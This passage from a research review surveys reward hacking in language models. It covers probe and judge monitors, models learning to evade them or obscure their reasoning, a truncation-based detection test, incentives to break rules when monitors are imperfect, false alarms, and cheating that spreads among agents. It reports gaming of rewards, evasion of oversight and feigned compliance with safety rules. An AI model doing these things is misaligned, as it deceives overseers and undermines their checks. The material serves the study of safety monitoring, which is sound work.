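| Biography training | Detail score | Claims supported by Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 23% |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 49% |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 11% |
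| Loophole, first judge | 0.93 | 9% |
| Loophole, improved judge | 0.40 | 32% |
| Loophole, improved probe | 0.88 | 11% |

The improved judge stopped the model from padding its biographies with invented facts, but the model remained less accurate than one trained without the loophole. The improved probe made little difference. Its training data had not prepared it for these exploits, and it caught only about 30 percent of them as they spread.

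Probes did better in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026). Subtracting reward when a probe detected an exploit kept exploits near zero in all three runs, and the models also got better at the real task. A second method, which built the probe's output into the formula that adjusts the network, usually failed as training went on. By step 720, the probes in this second method no longer flagged a set of known exploits at their original thresholds, even in runs where the model seldom cheated. Three runs are few, but they show that a reward penalty based on a probe does not always lead to evasion.

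### Measuring how much reasoning a model needs

Monitors can also examine the reasoning that many models write before answering, but this reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on math problems in which the problem number was the correct answer. The models learned to use this number while writing out plausible calculations.

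The researchers reasoned that an exploit usually takes less work than the task itself. They cut off a model's reasoning at several points, made it answer immediately, and recorded the average reward at each point. The area under the resulting curve is large if the model could have earned its reward early. The table gives two made-up examples.

| Reasoning kept | Honest solution: average reward | Exploit: average reward |
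|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.30 | 0.83 |

The test flags an answer if its area exceeds the model's average area before training. In one comparison on math problems, its F1 score was close to 1, while a language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. F1 combines the share of exploits found with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. On coding problems, the test scored about 0.6 and the language model scored below 0.1.

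The test also worked while models were still learning. Its score rose sharply when a model began to exploit the loophole and stayed flat in models that did not. Reasoning length and distance from the original policy rose similarly in both groups, so neither could be used to detect the exploit. Wang and colleagues could also identify which loophole a model was using by grouping answers by their scores.

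The test depends on exploits being easier than honest work, which is not always true. The NetHack agent's hallucination trick took thousands of turns of skilled play. A model that had found a much shorter correct solution might score high and be mistaken for a cheat. One small model learned to skip its reasoning altogether, which leaves the test no reasoning to cut off.

### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

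Developers may want to penalize a model when its written reasoning reveals an exploit. Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI study, led by Bowen Baker of the hide-and-seek project, which found that such penalties can teach the model to obscure its reasoning without stopping the exploit. The reasoning then becomes less useful for detecting exploits. Later research suggests that penalizing only the final output may have the same effect.

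Reasoning can also become less trustworthy as a by-product of training. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), a judge model compared models' reasoning with a written set of principles the models were supposed to follow, and rated it from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (only justifying a conclusion already reached). As training progressed, the models broke the principles more often and their reasoning became more self-justifying. Such justifications can mislead a monitor that reads them.

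### When breaking a rule pays despite the penalty

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes these incentives for agents in general. The agent earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns more on average after penalties, training can teach the agent to treat the rule as an obstacle instead of as evidence of what people want.

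Suppose an agent gets 10 points for completing a mission and loses 20 points for a detected violation. It succeeds 30 percent of the time within the rules and 90 percent of the time if it breaks them. Obeying earns 3 points on average. If the monitor catches half of all violations, breaking the rules earns 9 − 10 = −1, so obeying scores higher. If more training teaches the agent to evade the monitor and the detection rate falls to 20 percent, breaking the rules earns 9 − 4 = 5, and the training has made the agent less safe.

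Baum applies the argument to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. The argument explains how a model could understand a safety rule and still break it, but an analysis of incentives can't establish that this happened. Baum also doubts that separate alignment training will be enough, because an agent that can tell it apart from its other training may learn to follow safety rules in only one of the two. Baum thinks better monitors help, but that they lead to a contest in which even one loss for developers might be unacceptable.

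Wong and colleagues' coding results fit the argument, since models evaded monitors that made cheating profitable. But the probe kept exploits near zero in three runs, so agents don't always evade the monitor.

### False alarms on unusual solutions

A monitor should stop exploits without flagging valid but surprising solutions. None of these studies measures how often a monitor flags such solutions. They report false alarms only for correct or honest behavior in general.

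| Monitor | Exploits caught | Other answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 3.5% |
| Coding, Kimi K2.5 judge | 87% | 4.7% |
| Coding, DeepSeek V4 Flash judge | 84% | 11.1% |
| Coding, probe with a high threshold | 13% | 0.8% |
| Coding, probe with a low threshold | 88% | 39.7% |
| Medical chat, improved probe | 75% | 48.1% |
| Biography, improved probe | 68% | 32.2% |

Wong and colleagues calculated these figures from ordinary answers by Qwen3-4B, few of which are likely to be original. If one valid answer in 1,000 used a new approach, flagging every such answer would raise a monitor's overall false-alarm rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A rate of 3.5 percent therefore gives little information about how the judge would treat a solution like AlphaGo's move 37.

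A false alarm also hinders learning of a rare solution more than a common one. If a model finds a standard solution thousands of times, training will reinforce it even if the monitor wrongly penalizes 3.5 percent of those answers. Suppose instead that three of four attempts fail and earn a reward of 0.5, while the fourth succeeds with a method the model has never used. If the monitor doesn't flag the fourth attempt, it earns 3.5, and GRPO gives it a score of +1.73. If the monitor wrongly flags it, it also earns 0.5, all four scores are zero, and the model learns nothing from the success. The model may not try that method again for thousands of attempts.

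A monitor that wrongly flags 3.5 percent of answers at random would leave a new solution unflagged 96.5 percent of the time, but one with systematic errors might flag the same new method every time. The detectors that Pan and colleagues tested are especially likely to do this, because they score a policy by how much it differs from a trusted one. MONA has a similar weakness, because its overseers must approve a step before they know the outcome.

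False alarms can even weaken the monitor. In one coding run, a probe with a low threshold flagged about 60 percent of answers early in training, although the model never learned the exploit. Under the penalty, the model's internal activity shifted until the probe flagged almost nothing. The answers looked normal, but the probe then caught 48 percent of a collection of known exploits, down from 89 percent before the run. If the model had started cheating later, the probe would probably have missed much of it.

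Researchers could measure false alarms on novel solutions in settings like the coding task, where the original tests show whether an answer works. They could collect correct programs that use methods rare among the model's answers and check whether monitors flag them more often than standard solutions. In tasks without a reliable test, someone would first have to decide which surprising answers were valid.

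### Why early detection matters

An exploit becomes harder to detect as it spreads. In the coding runs with probes, models at first escaped detection because of errors the probe had made from the beginning. The models' internal activity shifted to avoid the probe only after exploits had become their main behavior. A developer who examined only the finished model would find both kinds of evasion and could not tell which came first.

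Learning to cheat can also lead a model to behave worse in other ways. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards and trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to follow safety rules. Because the hints made cheating likely, the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces cheating.

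Strict instructions against cheating made this worse. Some researchers have tried the opposite, inoculation prompting, which instructs a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterward. In *Steering RL Training*, the method gave only modest protection against learning the exploit itself, and results varied widely between runs.

Reinforcement learning does not always produce such broad changes. Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 became more attentive to its grader's preferences as training went on. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated their test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

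Cheating can spread among agents that work together, without any further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

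Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. Agents also carried the habit over to a different problem with an empty record. There, 70 percent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those whose earlier record had been empty. Vaid concludes that catching a cheat is not enough once other agents have seen it.
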